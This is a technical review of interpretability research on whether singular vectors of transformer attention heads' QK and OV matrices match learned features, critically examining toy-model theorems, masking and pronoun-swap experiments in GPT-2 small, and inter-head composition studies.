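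To test cases the theorem doesn't cover, the researchers fixed the features of a 10-dimensional toy model, stretched them along a random direction and trained only the head. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even when the unevenness was close to the largest measured in GPT-2. This match is weaker than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41 degrees and the researchers took the best match among 10 singular vectors. A random direction in 10 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.6 with the nearest of 10 perpendicular axes. Multiplying each singular vector by Σ_X to undo the whitening improved the match considerably, but in a real model one would have to estimate Σ_X without knowing the features.

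Franco and colleagues raise the possibility that in real models some singular vectors match these crowded directions instead of features. This may be true of the top OV vectors in GPT-2 medium. Millidge and Black found that the token lists for those vectors contain mostly very common or very rare tokens.

The theorem about perpendicular features has a limitation similar to that of the whitening theorem. It holds the QK matrix fixed and adds a penalty for overlap between two key features. It follows almost directly from this penalty that if a perpendicular arrangement produces the desired attention equally well, the best solution must be perpendicular. Language model training has no such penalty, although overlap presumably makes the model's predictions worse and so increases the loss.

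Franco and colleagues also tested heads that had to respond to more pairs than they had dimensions. In a five-dimensional head given up to 10 pairs, most singular vectors still matched one feature each, but the features with the lowest target strengths all shared the vector with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish those features, so it could match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another. A ten-dimensional head with up to 20 pairs behaved the same way. If real heads worked like this, the top singular vectors would be more reliable than the last ones.

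### A prediction tested in Pythia and GPT-2

Without known features, researchers can't measure alignment in a language model directly, so Franco and colleagues tested one of its consequences. The score between a query token q and a key token t splits into one term per singular pair:

q^T W_QK t = σ_1 (q · u_1)(v_1 · t) + σ_2 (q · u_2)(v_2 · t) + …

where σ_k is a singular value of the QK matrix. If a head attends because of one feature pair, and that pair matches one singular pair, a single term should be large. This is called sparse attention decomposition. Since softmax depends only on differences between scores, the later paper replaces t with its difference from the average of the other key tokens.

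Franco and Crovella first reported the pattern in GPT-2 small, on 256 indirect-object prompts. They treated the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms were signal, and often only two or three. The number depended on the head's function. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used one term, while an S-inhibition head consistently used about six. A head that detects duplicate tokens used a wide range, as one would expect if it has to compare whole tokens. Counts were similarly small on text unrelated to the task.

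The 2026 paper tracked 12 heads of Pythia-160M through training on a single indirect-object prompt. By the end of training, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for a head's attention to the relevant token. A few singular vectors were also enough for most heads in GPT-2 across 128 prompts. In the toy model, the terms also became sparse as features and singular vectors aligned, but only for token pairs that contained a feature the head detected.

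These counts can exaggerate sparsity because positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose the terms are 3, 2, −2 and −2, which sum to 1. The largest term exceeds the total, so the count is one, even though all four terms are large. Franco and Crovella's method of discarding noise also gives a count of one. The 2026 paper also uses a measure based on absolute values, which likewise showed sparsity increasing during training.

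In several Pythia heads, the largest terms came from some of the smallest singular values, which rules out the explanation that a few large singular values dominate the score. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated both sets of singular vectors but kept the singular values, the sparsity disappeared. The trained directions must therefore have a special relation to the tokens the head receives.

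Rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values fixed produces a matrix the model never learned, so the rotation control doesn't show that the SVD is the best way to decompose the original matrix. As with the labels, a closer comparison would rotate the basis within the head's subspaces while leaving the matrix unchanged.

The importance of small singular values also fits poorly with the toy model, where weak features concentrate on the last singular vector. Vectors that are important in Pythia are therefore among those that the toy model gives the least reason to trust. The conflict may not be serious, since large coefficients can compensate for a small singular value, but it means that the toy model's clear division between top and bottom vectors may not apply to real heads.

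Sparse terms are compatible with more than one account of how features are encoded. Franco and Crovella expected each feature in a nearly perpendicular set to be spread over a few singular vectors, rather than matched to one. This would let a head recognise more than 64 features, and would also produce the small numbers of terms they observed. Later work on circuit tracing, including *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), builds on these sparse terms and can work with small groups of vectors.

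### What carries over to the OV matrix

The QK results don't necessarily apply to OV matrices, because a QK matrix has to detect a feature in each of two tokens, while an OV matrix detects features in one input and writes a vector. Working out which OV matrix would best perform a single task can show how this difference matters.

Suppose the head's input is c = f_1 x_1 + f_2 x_2 + …, where the strengths f_i are uncorrelated, have mean zero and all have the same variance. The head should write f_1 y_1 and ignore everything else. The best matrix W, in the least-squares sense, makes the average of |W c − f_1 y_1|² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

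W E[c c^T] = E[f_1 y_1 c^T]

where E is the average over inputs. Let v be the variance of the strengths and Σ the sum of x_i x_i^T over all features. The left side is v W Σ. On the right, only the x_1 term survives, because f_1 is uncorrelated with the other strengths, leaving v y_1 x_1^T. If Σ is invertible, then

W = y_1 (Σ^-1 x_1)^T

This matrix has rank one. Its write direction is exactly y_1, and its read direction is proportional to Σ^-1 x_1. This result follows from standard regression under these assumptions and is not a published finding about trained heads.

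The whitening affects only the read side. In the QK theorem both singular vectors can differ from their features, but here the write direction matches its feature however much the input features overlap. If trained heads resemble this model at all, write directions are the better candidates for features, and read directions are better understood as detectors. For example, if two input features are 60 degrees apart in a plane, the best read direction for x_1 is perpendicular to x_2 and 30 degrees from x_1, so it responds to x_1 and does not respond to x_2. An experiment that adds this read direction to the residual stream would raise x_1 and lower x_2, because the direction equals 1.15 x_1 − 0.58 x_2.

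The clean result for the write direction no longer holds when the head has two tasks. Suppose the head should also write f_2 y_2, with y_2 perpendicular to y_1. The best matrix maps x_1 exactly to y_1 and x_2 exactly to y_2. Its singular values are 1.41 and 0.82, and its write directions are (y_1 − y_2)/1.41 and (y_1 + y_2)/1.41. Neither write direction is an intended output, and neither read direction is a feature. The leading pair was the sum in the earlier example and is now the difference, because whitening has replaced two overlapping inputs with detectors that point partly away from each other.

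Another difference is that nothing selects among the OV terms. A QK term is the product of two coefficients, so it is large only when both tokens match their directions, and softmax then amplifies the differences between the total scores. The OV output is a sum of s_k a_k w_k, in which every term with a nonzero coefficient contributes to the output. Softmax determines only which tokens enter the head's input, not which of their features the head passes on. Each token contains many features, and averaging several tokens adds more.

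Products also look sparser than single coefficients even when nothing is aligned. The sparsity measure that Franco and colleagues use equals 1 when all terms are equal and is lower when the terms are sparser. If all coefficients were drawn independently from a normal distribution and all singular values were equal, it would be about 0.64 for the OV terms, which each contain one coefficient, and about 0.41 for the QK terms, which each contain a product of two. An OV version of their test would therefore need its own baseline, such as how concentrated the head's output is in other orthogonal bases of its output subspace.

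Each attention head has a single OV matrix for all distances between tokens, which avoids one complication of the QK case. Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys, but not values, by an amount that depends on their positions. The effective QK matrix therefore changes with the distance between tokens, although Franco and colleagues found that alignment could still occur in a toy model with such rotations.

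### Features spread over several heads

So far, each feature has belonged to one head. If several heads process a feature together, the singular vectors of any one head may give an incomplete or misleading picture of it. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan explored this possibility in the same May 2023 collection of notes from Anthropic by training one-layer transformers on sequences containing skip-trigrams, patterns in which token A followed later by token B predicts token C.

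Jermyn and colleagues chose patterns that a single head can't handle together. For example, 0 followed later by 1 should predict 4, while 0 followed later by 2 should predict 5. When a head attends back to 0, its OV circuit receives the same input in both cases. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* attributes the problem to the OV circuit receiving only half of the information, the token attended to. The models spread each pattern over at least two heads, which Jermyn and colleagues called attention head superposition.

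The researchers later revised this interpretation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah showed that two heads can solve many such patterns exactly. One head always attends to the current token and promotes its partner, so 1 promotes 4 and 2 promotes 5. If 0 is present, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. They were no longer sure that superposition was the best description. Models trained on the task did not separate the two roles cleanly, and each head handled some of the patterns.

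The revised example still shows that interpreting singular vectors one head at a time can mislead. Vocabulary projection could correctly label a write direction in the first head "4", but only the two heads together implement the condition that 0 must have come earlier. Ablating the matching direction in the second head would make the model predict 4 after every 1. A researcher who saw only that result might conclude that the second head suppresses 4, when it actually makes the prediction depend on an earlier 0.

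A later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives a clearer case of superposition. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly defined five ideal heads, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and trained a model with only two heads to imitate them. The model learned to blend the five attention patterns into two and used the same blend for the OV matrices. When the OV matrices were sparse, the geometry of the five ideal heads closely resembled that of features in superposition. This effect mostly disappeared with dense OV matrices.

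Each OV matrix in the small model is thus a weighted sum of several ideal ones. The SVD of a sum generally doesn't recover the singular vectors of its parts unless the parts' read directions are perpendicular to each other and their write directions are too. Decomposing the two heads separately would therefore return directions that mix those of the ideal matrices.

Trained language models also show evidence of such sharing. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. Each replacement has thousands of small units, but only a few dozen in Pythia, or about a hundred in Llama, are active at each token. Every unit reads one direction and writes one direction, like a singular pair, but the units' directions need not be perpendicular. About 25%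 of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads. One unit in Pythia, which predicts "you" when "you" followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, was divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7.

This leaves about three quarters of the units mainly in one head, where a singular vector could in principle match them. It doesn't show that OV features are one-dimensional, because He and colleagues restricted the OV part of every unit to one dimension. They could not restrict the QK part in the same way without a large loss of accuracy, and they suggest that it may need several dimensions. That fits the view that a small group of QK singular vectors, rather than a single pair, determines where a head attends.

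Even where the units exist, interference can hide them in the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, rather than its behaviour on one example. The unwanted half of y_2 in the first example is a simple case. The weights contain a real connection from x_1 to y_2, but it exists only because x_1 overlaps with x_2. If the two features never occur in contexts where this matters, training puts little pressure on the model to remove the connection, and the SVD does not distinguish it from the connections the model needs.

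## Evidence from interventions in trained language models

Unlike decomposing the matrix, changing a connection in the weights and rerunning the model can show whether the predictions depend on that connection. Researchers have tested OV singular directions this way by masking or swapping their coefficients and measuring the predictions, and by tracing how a write direction affects a later head's attention.

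### Masking directions in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, asked how few singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a given task. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of all 144 heads and the input and output matrices of all 12 MLPs. Each singular direction got a mask m_k between 0 and 1. With the model's weights frozen, they trained the masks to minimise

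KL(original predictions, masked predictions) + λ × (sum of the masks)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant λ, here 0.00015, sets the penalty for keeping a direction. A low mask value replaces a direction's coefficient with the counterfactual one, except for QK directions, whose coefficients it only shrinks.

The experiments used the indirect-object, pronoun and greater-than tasks. In the pronoun task, the model should continue "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the greater-than task, it should continue "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14. Each task had its own masks, and the test prompts were separate from the 1,000 or 2,000 used for training.

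| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

If the paper uses natural logarithms, a KL divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model gives tokens drawn from the original model's predictions about 19% less probability than the original does, as a geometric average. Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which both models have the same top token, and it is only a third on the greater-than task. Many years are correct answers on that task, so the top token may often change from one valid year to another, but this can't be checked without an accuracy figure. The claim that over 95% of directions can be removed with little effect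 is much better supported for the pronoun task than for the greater-than task.

The remaining circuits are larger than the percentages suggest. GPT-2 small has 144 × (64 + 65) directions in its attention matrices and about 1,540 in each layer's MLP, or some 37,000 in total. The 8.7% that survive on the indirect-object task are about 3,200 directions, or nearly 270 per layer, although Ahmad and colleagues describe the masks as keeping only a handful in each. The pronoun task keeps about 1,200. These totals combine the QK, OV and MLP matrices, so they don't show what share of the OV directions survived.

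"Removing" an OV direction here means replacing its coefficient with the one from the counterfactual prompt, so the head still writes along that direction. The result means that about 9% of the directions carry most of the information that distinguishes an indirect-object prompt from its counterfactual. The other directions may supply grammar, common words and everything else the two prompts share, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 small could run on 9% of its directions.

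Ahmad and colleagues compared their learned masks with two baselines, one that kept the directions with the largest singular values and one that kept a random selection. They report that the learned masks had a substantially lower KL divergence than either baseline, but the main text gives no figures. The learned masks should do better on this measure because they were trained to minimise it. The comparison with the largest singular values still suggests that gain alone is a poor guide to which directions a task needs. Neither baseline tests whether masks would be equally sparse in some other basis. That test requires the matched controls described in the next section.

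The masks also agree with earlier work on heads. Name movers, backup name movers and S-inhibition heads had high mask values, while heads outside the known circuit had values near zero. The masks usually kept several OV directions in each important head. The agreement with earlier work is a good check that training found the right heads, but it doesn't establish that each remaining direction has its own function.

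### Swapping "he" and "she"

The study's most direct test of OV directions concerns pronouns. Ahmad and colleagues call the vocabulary projection of an OV write direction a "logit receptor". They selected directions whose top tokens were pronouns and averaged the coefficients separately over prompts about men and prompts about women.

| Singular pair | s_k | Top tokens include | Mean a_k, "he" prompts | Mean a_k, "she" prompts | s_k × difference | Mask |
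|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10.9, first | 9.15 | her, she | −0.27 | 0.65 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Head 10.9, second | 7.87 | her, she | −0.24 | 0.51 | 5.9 | 0.82 |
| Head 9.7, second | 8.87 | his, he | 0.12 | −0.45 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Head 11.8, seventh | 6.52 | his, him | 0.13 | −0.41 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| Head 11.7, first | 22.07 | herself, her | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |

The second-to-last column is the gain times the difference between the two mean coefficients, which is the size of the average change in the head's output along w_k when the gender in the prompt changes.

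In the first four rows, the coefficient separates the two kinds of prompt. For the first pair of head 10.9, the means are 0.93 apart and the standard deviation within each group is about 0.04. The second pair of head 9.7 has "his" and "he" at the top of its token list, but its coefficient is about four times as large in magnitude on "she" prompts, where it is negative. Along this direction, the head mainly lowers masculine pronouns after a woman's name and only weakly raises them after a man's.

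To test whether these directions affect the prediction, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each coefficient a_k with a_k', its mean over prompts of the opposite gender. For each chosen direction they calculated

f s_k (a_k' − a_k) w_k

and added the sum of these vectors to the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer. Then they applied the final normalisation and the unembedding. The number f amplifies the change, and f = 1 is an ordinary swap.

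The paper describes f as scaling the singular value. Since f multiplies only the change, it is clearer to say that the edit moves the coefficient from a_k to a_k + f (a_k' − a_k). For head 9.7 on an average "he" prompt, f = 1 moves the coefficient from 0.12 to −0.45, its usual value on "she" prompts. With f = 2 it reaches −1.02, and with f = 20 about −11.2. Within each group of prompts, this coefficient normally varies by about 0.03.

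The results below give the average margin, which is the logit of the correct pronoun minus the logit of the other pronoun. The percentages in brackets are flip rates, the share of initially correct predictions that changed to the other pronoun.

| Directions swapped | Prompts | Unedited margin | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 5 | f = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | "he" | 2.53 | −1.10 (83.5%) | −3.82 (100%) | −11.80 (100%) | −42.31 (100%) |
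| All | "she" | 2.84 | 1.01 (4.7%) | −1.73 (67.0%) | −9.87 (100%) | −40.82 (100%) |
| Masculine only | "he" | 2.53 | 0.60 (8.9%) | −0.44 (43.0%) | −3.53 (100%) | −18.15 (100%) |
| Feminine only | "she" | 2.84 | 2.05 (2.8%) | 0.35 (12.3%) | −4.75 (99.1%) | −27.59 (100%) |

Ahmad and colleagues need to amplify their interventions to flip pronoun predictions with the perfect accuracy they describe. An ordinary swap flips most "he" predictions but hardly any "she" predictions. Doubling the change flips all the "he" predictions and two thirds of the "she" predictions. Margins of about −42 occur only when the change is amplified by a factor of 20, which takes the coefficients far outside the range the model produces on these prompts.

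### What the pronoun swap measures

The published margins suggest that much of the gap between 83.5% and 4.7% is an artefact rather than a finding about how GPT-2 small handles gender. Going from f = 1 to f = 2 lowers the margin by 2.72 on "he" prompts and by 2.74 on "she" prompts, so the directions have practically the same effect on both. The decline is close to linear at these small factors. Extending it back to f = 0, where the edit adds nothing, gives margins of 1.62 and 3.75, but these should equal the unedited margins of 2.53 and 2.84.

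The two partial swaps use different sets of directions, but at f = 0 they give the same pair of values to within 0.02. So the edited results seem to contain a constant shift of about 0.9 logits toward "she" that is unrelated to the singular directions. The table doesn't show the cause, but it is probably a term, such as a bias, that enters only one of the two logit calculations. Without this shift, an ordinary swap would leave both groups of prompts close to a tie between the pronouns, at about −0.2 and 0.1.

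From the same numbers, we can estimate that the chosen directions carry about half of the gender signal that reaches the logits. To make an average "he" prompt look like an average "she" prompt, an edit must lower the margin from 2.53 to −2.84, a distance of 5.37 logits. The ordinary swap covers 2.73 of these on average over the two groups, and the constant shift cancels out of this average. Half is a large share if the directions are only a few of GPT-2 small's 9,216 singular vector pairs. The paper's list of directions is open-ended, so their exact number is uncertain, but its table of examples suggests that it is small.

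This claim is also more modest than Ahmad and colleagues' claim that these directions directly control pronoun prediction. They made their edit after the last layer, and they had selected directions whose vocabulary projections already pointed to pronouns. Lowering the coefficient of a direction whose top tokens include "he" and "his" was bound to lower the logits of those words. The experiment therefore tested only the size of the effect, which was not very small.

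Heads 9.7 and 10.9 write to the residual stream well before the last layer, so later components would respond to an edit made at the heads' own outputs. The total effect could be larger or smaller than that of the final-layer edit.

Ahmad and colleagues also infer from the partial swaps that the directions contribute additively. Per unit of f, the masculine directions lower the margin by 1.04 and the feminine ones by 1.70, which sum to the 2.74 for all directions. This additivity comes from where the edit is made, because any vectors added after the last layer would have additive effects until normalisation interfered. Interactions between the directions could appear only if the edit were made earlier.

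Two smaller irregularities are reasons for caution about the published figures. At f = 20, the margins for the masculine-only and feminine-only swaps imply drops of 20.7 and 30.4 logits, but a companion table lists 21.4 and 19.9. Also, from f = 5 upward, the swap meant to push "she" prompts toward "he" did the opposite in a few cases. It changed the prediction to "she" for a third of the "she" prompts that the model had wrongly completed with "he". This can happen when a prompt's coefficient already lies beyond the "he" average, because the difference a_k' − a_k then has the reverse sign and amplifying it pushes the prediction toward "she".

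### Gain and causal importance

The mask for the first singular pair of head 11.7 is almost zero, even though the pair has by far the largest singular value in the pronoun table and its top tokens are plainly feminine. A researcher choosing directions by those criteria would start with it. Ahmad and colleagues explain the low mask by the pair's coefficient, which averages 0.755 on "he" prompts and 0.774 on "she" prompts, and so carries hardly any information about whether the prompt concerns a woman.

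The explanation is convincing, but the direction can matter even though its mask is near zero. Multiplying the gain by the coefficient shows that the head writes about 17 units along this direction on every prompt. This acts like a constant push toward feminine pronouns, and part of it may come from the biases that the paper folds into the OV matrix. Swapping in the counterfactual value changes almost nothing because the two values are nearly equal. Setting the coefficient to zero would remove the push and might well tilt the model toward "he" on all prompts.

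Masks of this kind measure whether a direction carries information that differs between a prompt and its counterfactual, while zero ablation measures whether the model depends on the direction's output at all. A direction can matter a great deal under zero ablation and not at all under the mask, so a ranking of directions by "causal importance" is incomplete unless it specifies the intervention.

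At least three quantities matter for a contrast between two prompts: the gain s_k, the difference in a_k between the prompts, and how strongly later components respond to w_k. The singular value gives only the gain. In the pronoun table, the leading pair of head 10.9 has less than half the gain of the leading pair of head 11.7, but the product of its gain and the difference in a_k is about 20 times larger.

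Even this product doesn't fully explain the masks. The 31st pair of head 6.3 has plural pronouns such as "they" among its top tokens, a gain of 4.64 and mean coefficients only 0.08 apart. Its product is 0.38, slightly below the 0.42 of head 11.7's first pair, but its mask is 1.00. This may be because five more layers can act on what a head in layer 6 writes, whereas only one MLP comes after a head in layer 11. Training the masks on complete runs accounts for such indirect effects, but the pronoun swap doesn't. The averages could also hide larger differences between individual prompts and their counterfactuals.

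When building a shortlist, it is better to record coefficients before discarding pairs, because a cut-off by singular value would have kept the nearly constant direction in head 11.7 and could have dropped the one in head 6.3.

### Following a write direction into a later head

The pronoun swap bypasses the rest of the network, so it can't test a direction that works by influencing another component. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), an earlier study, tested such directions while examining how one head passes information to another several layers later. It proposes that heads communicate through subspaces of only one or two dimensions. The experiments were mainly on GPT-2 small, with some on Pythia-160M.

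Their starting point was the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how strongly one weight matrix reads what an earlier one writes. Suppose the output of an earlier head enters the query of a later head. The score is then

CS = ‖W_OV^T W_QK‖ / (‖W_OV‖ ‖W_QK‖)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head, W_QK to the later one, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. A high score means that much of what the first head can write falls where the second head's query is sensitive.

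For whole heads, Merullo and colleagues found the scores too noisy to use. Pairs of heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then replaced W_OV with one of its singular pieces, s_k w_k r_k^T, and scored each piece separately. The gain s_k and the read direction cancel, which leaves

CS_k = ‖W_QK^T w_k‖ / ‖W_QK‖

A piece's score depends only on its write direction, and a pair with a small singular value can score as high as any other.

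Splitting the matrix helps because one strong connection among 64 barely raises the score of the whole head. The squared score of the head is a weighted average of the squared scores of its pieces, with weights proportional to s_k². If all the gains are equal, 63 pieces score 0.04 (roughly what a random direction would score in GPT-2 small), and the remaining piece scores 0.2, the whole head scores only about 0.047.

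Merullo and colleagues applied this to the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which redirect the attention of name mover head 9.9 in the indirect-object task. One piece stood out in each head. The strongest piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Two pieces stood out in head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens and feeds the value input of the S-inhibition heads. They found no such low-dimensional channel in a third type of connection, which runs from a head that attends to the previous token into the key input of a later head.

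#### Deleting one piece

A high composition score describes only the weights. To test whether it reflects what happens when the model runs, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of an S-inhibition head to zero and measured how head 9.9 divided its attention. Their inhibition score is the attention that 9.9 pays to the indirect object minus the attention it pays to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all attention goes to the indirect object, −1 if it all goes to the repeated name, and 0 if both get the same amount.

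Removing the piece with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. A small drop is unsurprising because the edit removes only one of 64 pieces from one of four heads that send similar signals, and the other three keep working. The researchers used the weights alone to predict which piece to remove, so the result is good evidence that the composition score finds directions the model uses.

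#### Setting the head's output by hand

In a second experiment, Merullo and colleagues replaced an S-inhibition head's output with α w_k, where w_k is the write direction of the head's strongest piece and α is a number they chose. The dataset had 200 sentences, half with the indirect object first ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to") and half with the repeated name first.

Scaling down a direction in head 8.10 made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it up made head 9.9 avoid the second, whether or not the avoided name was the repeated one. Scaling down therefore helped the model when the repeated name came first and hurt it when the indirect object came first, and scaling up did the reverse. This means the direction represents the names' relative position, not the names themselves or which one is correct. Wang and colleagues had already reported a positional signal in these heads,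 but the new experiment isolated it in a single direction.

Fixing the head's output also rules out the possibility that the output carried the identity of the names, because the replaced output contains nothing that the head read from the sentence. Random heads and the other pieces of the same heads didn't produce the effect.

In a related result, adding or removing the signal in head 3.0's two-piece channel at one of the names changed which name head 9.9 avoided. This intervention had to use a plane, which fits the view that the right unit is sometimes a small subspace rather than a single singular vector.

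The experiment on head 8.10 is stronger evidence than the pronoun swap that an OV singular vector can be a feature, because the direction represents a definite property and changing it alters a specific later computation that vocabulary projection couldn't have predicted. However, the sentences come from a template with only two names, so the only positional distinction the experiment can test is whether a name comes first or second. The control directions were also other singular vectors, so they show that this singular vector differs from those vectors, but not that it works better than a slightly rotated version of itself.

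#### From two names to longer lists

Merullo and colleagues built a second task, called Laundry List, to test the model with more than two candidates. The model has to recall an item from a list in the prompt. Its accuracy falls as the list grows and varies widely with the item's position, even though attention can in principle reach any earlier token equally well.

The study links this failure to the same inhibition mechanism. A three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations indexes the items by position, and moving within it changes which item the model selects. As the list gets longer, more items share the subspace, and the model selects the right one less reliably. Shifting the representations within the subspace, or editing the weights that produce them, often improved accuracy on the task by more than 20%.

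An intervention that improves a model's performance is stronger evidence than one that damages it, because almost any careless edit can lower accuracy, but a large improvement requires changing something relevant in roughly the right way. The result supports the account of positional indexing. The implication for singular vectors is more mixed, because distinguishing the items takes three dimensions rather than a single direction.

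The decomposed scores may also help find circuits. Once Merullo and colleagues knew which piece one pair of heads used, they searched for other heads that scored highly with the same piece. The search recovered a signal for almost the entire indirect-object circuit without running the model. It started from heads whose roles were already known, so it is not yet a way to analyse an unfamiliar model.

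### Causal evidence from the QK matrix

Ahmad and colleagues' fullest account of a single head describes three functions in name mover 9.6. These functions concern the QK matrix, though they are easy to mistake for evidence about the OV matrix. The first QK direction gives a very high score to the first token of any sequence. The seventh separates people and objects from actions, with average scores of 3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th picks out names, often scoring the first mention higher than the second. The learned masks for these directions are 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, respectively.

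These directions help determine which tokens the head attends to, but the head copies names through its OV matrix. Splitting the QK matrix into functions therefore gives little evidence about whether the copying also splits. Ahmad's team gave similar QK descriptions for heads 9.9 and 10.0, but the strength of the evidence varies. In head 9.9, one direction scores a repeated name 2.3 points lower than its first mention, as an inhibition signal should. In head 10.0, a direction that supposedly favours the indirect object does so in only 54–59% of cases.

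The descriptions come from comparing the scores of different tokens. The masks add causal evidence that the task depends on a direction, but they don't test the function assigned to it. In the greater-than task, a direction can fit its description on most prompts and still be unnecessary. Correct answers depend on the last two digits of the first year. In head 9.1, the 26th QK direction gives those digits the highest score in 91% of prompts, yet its mask is 0.00003. The 59th does so in 82% of prompts and has a mask of 1.00. Several directions in this head attend to the same digits, so training may have dropped one that was redundant.

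Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from the head that receives a signal. Building on their earlier sparse decomposition of attention scores, they use the singular vectors of QK matrices to find low-dimensional signals that components write into tokens and later heads read. They report that these signals have a provable causal relationship to the attention patterns. Their method traces a circuit for a particular prompt in one forward pass, and the circuits show what they call surprising coordination between heads across the model.

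Their causal claim is about where heads attend, and an attention pattern can change without altering the final prediction. For the OV matrix, their approach raises a question about which head's directions one should use to describe a message. Merullo and colleagues describe it by the write directions of the sender, while Franco and Crovella describe it by the singular vectors of the receiver. The composition score connects the two. If u_i are the query-side singular vectors of the later head's QK matrix and σ_i are its singular values, then

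CS_k² = (σ_1² (w_k · u_1)² + σ_2² (w_k · u_2)² + …) / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

A high score can come from one close match between w_k and some u_i, or from moderate overlaps with several. In the first case, the sender and receiver share nearly the same direction, which is a reasonable candidate for a feature of both. In the second, a single direction for the sender overlaps with several of the receiver's. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but computing the separate dot products would.

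### Larger models and unrelated text

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They decompose each matrix separately, which may hide behaviour that arises from interactions between components. Tasks may also depend on weaker directions, or on combinations that a mask on individual directions can't capture. The training objective rewards masks that preserve the model's output, which doesn't fully separate directions that cause the behaviour from those that merely accompany it. They propose following up with causal tracing or activation patching, which would address the main weakness of the pronoun swap. These methods copy internal values from one run into another and run the rest of the network on them.

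They tested only GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and leave open whether the method works on larger or instruction-tuned models. Merullo and colleagues' second model is about the same size. The tasks are also narrow. All use short templates with one correct word or a small set of correct numbers, and a clean contrast between two prompts. Choosing a counterfactual is much harder for an open-ended request, where no single changed word separates one behaviour from another.

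Related methods have been applied to models other than GPT-2 small. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, covers models across the GPT-2 family and measures how much each singular subspace contributes directly to predictions. But it decomposes the MLP matrices, so its results don't carry over to the OV matrix. Gentile and colleagues edited OV matrices in a CLIP network that has more layers and heads than GPT-2 small, but that network encodes images.

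Side effects matter most for permanent edits, such as rescaling a singular value. The pronoun experiments measure only margins and flips on pronoun prompts. The write directions also raise or lower "his", "her" and "himself", which are common in ordinary text, so rescaling a singular value by a factor of 20 would presumably disturb the model's predictions on much of that text. This could be checked simply by applying the edit to a large sample of unrelated text and reporting the KL divergence from the unedited model alongside the flip rate. Flipping two thirds of the pronouns with little effect on other text would be better evidence about the direction than flipping all of them while damaging everything else.

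## Evidence from comparisons with other directions

Masking and swapping experiments show that some OV write directions affect a model's predictions, but another direction in the same head might work as well or better. No published experiment appears to have compared OV singular vectors with the main alternatives on the same head and task, with edits of the same size. Ahmad and colleagues trained masks on GPT-2 small and used other selections of singular vectors as baselines. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares SAE directions with mean differences, probe weights and principal components in diffusion language models, but doesn't include singular vectors. Results from separate papers can't be used to rank the directions because the models, tasks and edit sizes differ.

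### What each method looks for

| Source of directions | What it optimises | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV singular vectors | Gain from input to output, with perpendicular directions | The weights | Mixes features that overlap or have similar strengths |
| Principal components | Variance of the activations | Unlabelled text or contrasting prompts | Follows variation that the behaviour doesn't depend on |
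| Difference of means | Distance between the average activations of two groups | Two contrasting sets of prompts | Picks up anything else that differs between the sets |
| Trained probe | Accuracy in predicting a label | Labelled activations | Relies on directions the model doesn't use |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | The right change in output after a swap | Pairs of prompts with known correct outputs | Opens a pathway the model doesn't normally use |
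| SAE | Accurate reconstruction from a few active directions | A large sample of activations | Loses information that matters, or splits one feature into several |
| Parameter decomposition | Stable output when most pieces of the weights are missing | Text and a long training run | Overlooks combinations of pieces that matter |

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common ways to use mean differences. Contrastive activation addition averages the difference between paired prompts at the last token of one layer, then adds the result at every position during generation. Inference-time intervention is the closest alternative to OV singular vectors because it works inside individual heads. It trains a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, keeps the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts their activations along the difference between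 the mean activations for true and false answers. The shift reaches the residual stream through W_O, so it is always a weighted sum of the head's write directions.

These methods can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose a head's output varies only along w_1 and w_2. Its average is (1, 1) on "she" prompts and (−1, −1) on "he" prompts, and within each group the variance is 1 along w_1 and 4 along w_2. The difference of means points along (0.71, 0.71). The first principal component is (0.29, 0.96), because the output varies most along w_2. A linear probe gives (0.97, 0.24), because w_1 is less noisy and so a better predictor. The direction DAS finds would depend on how later layers respond, which this example doesn't specify.

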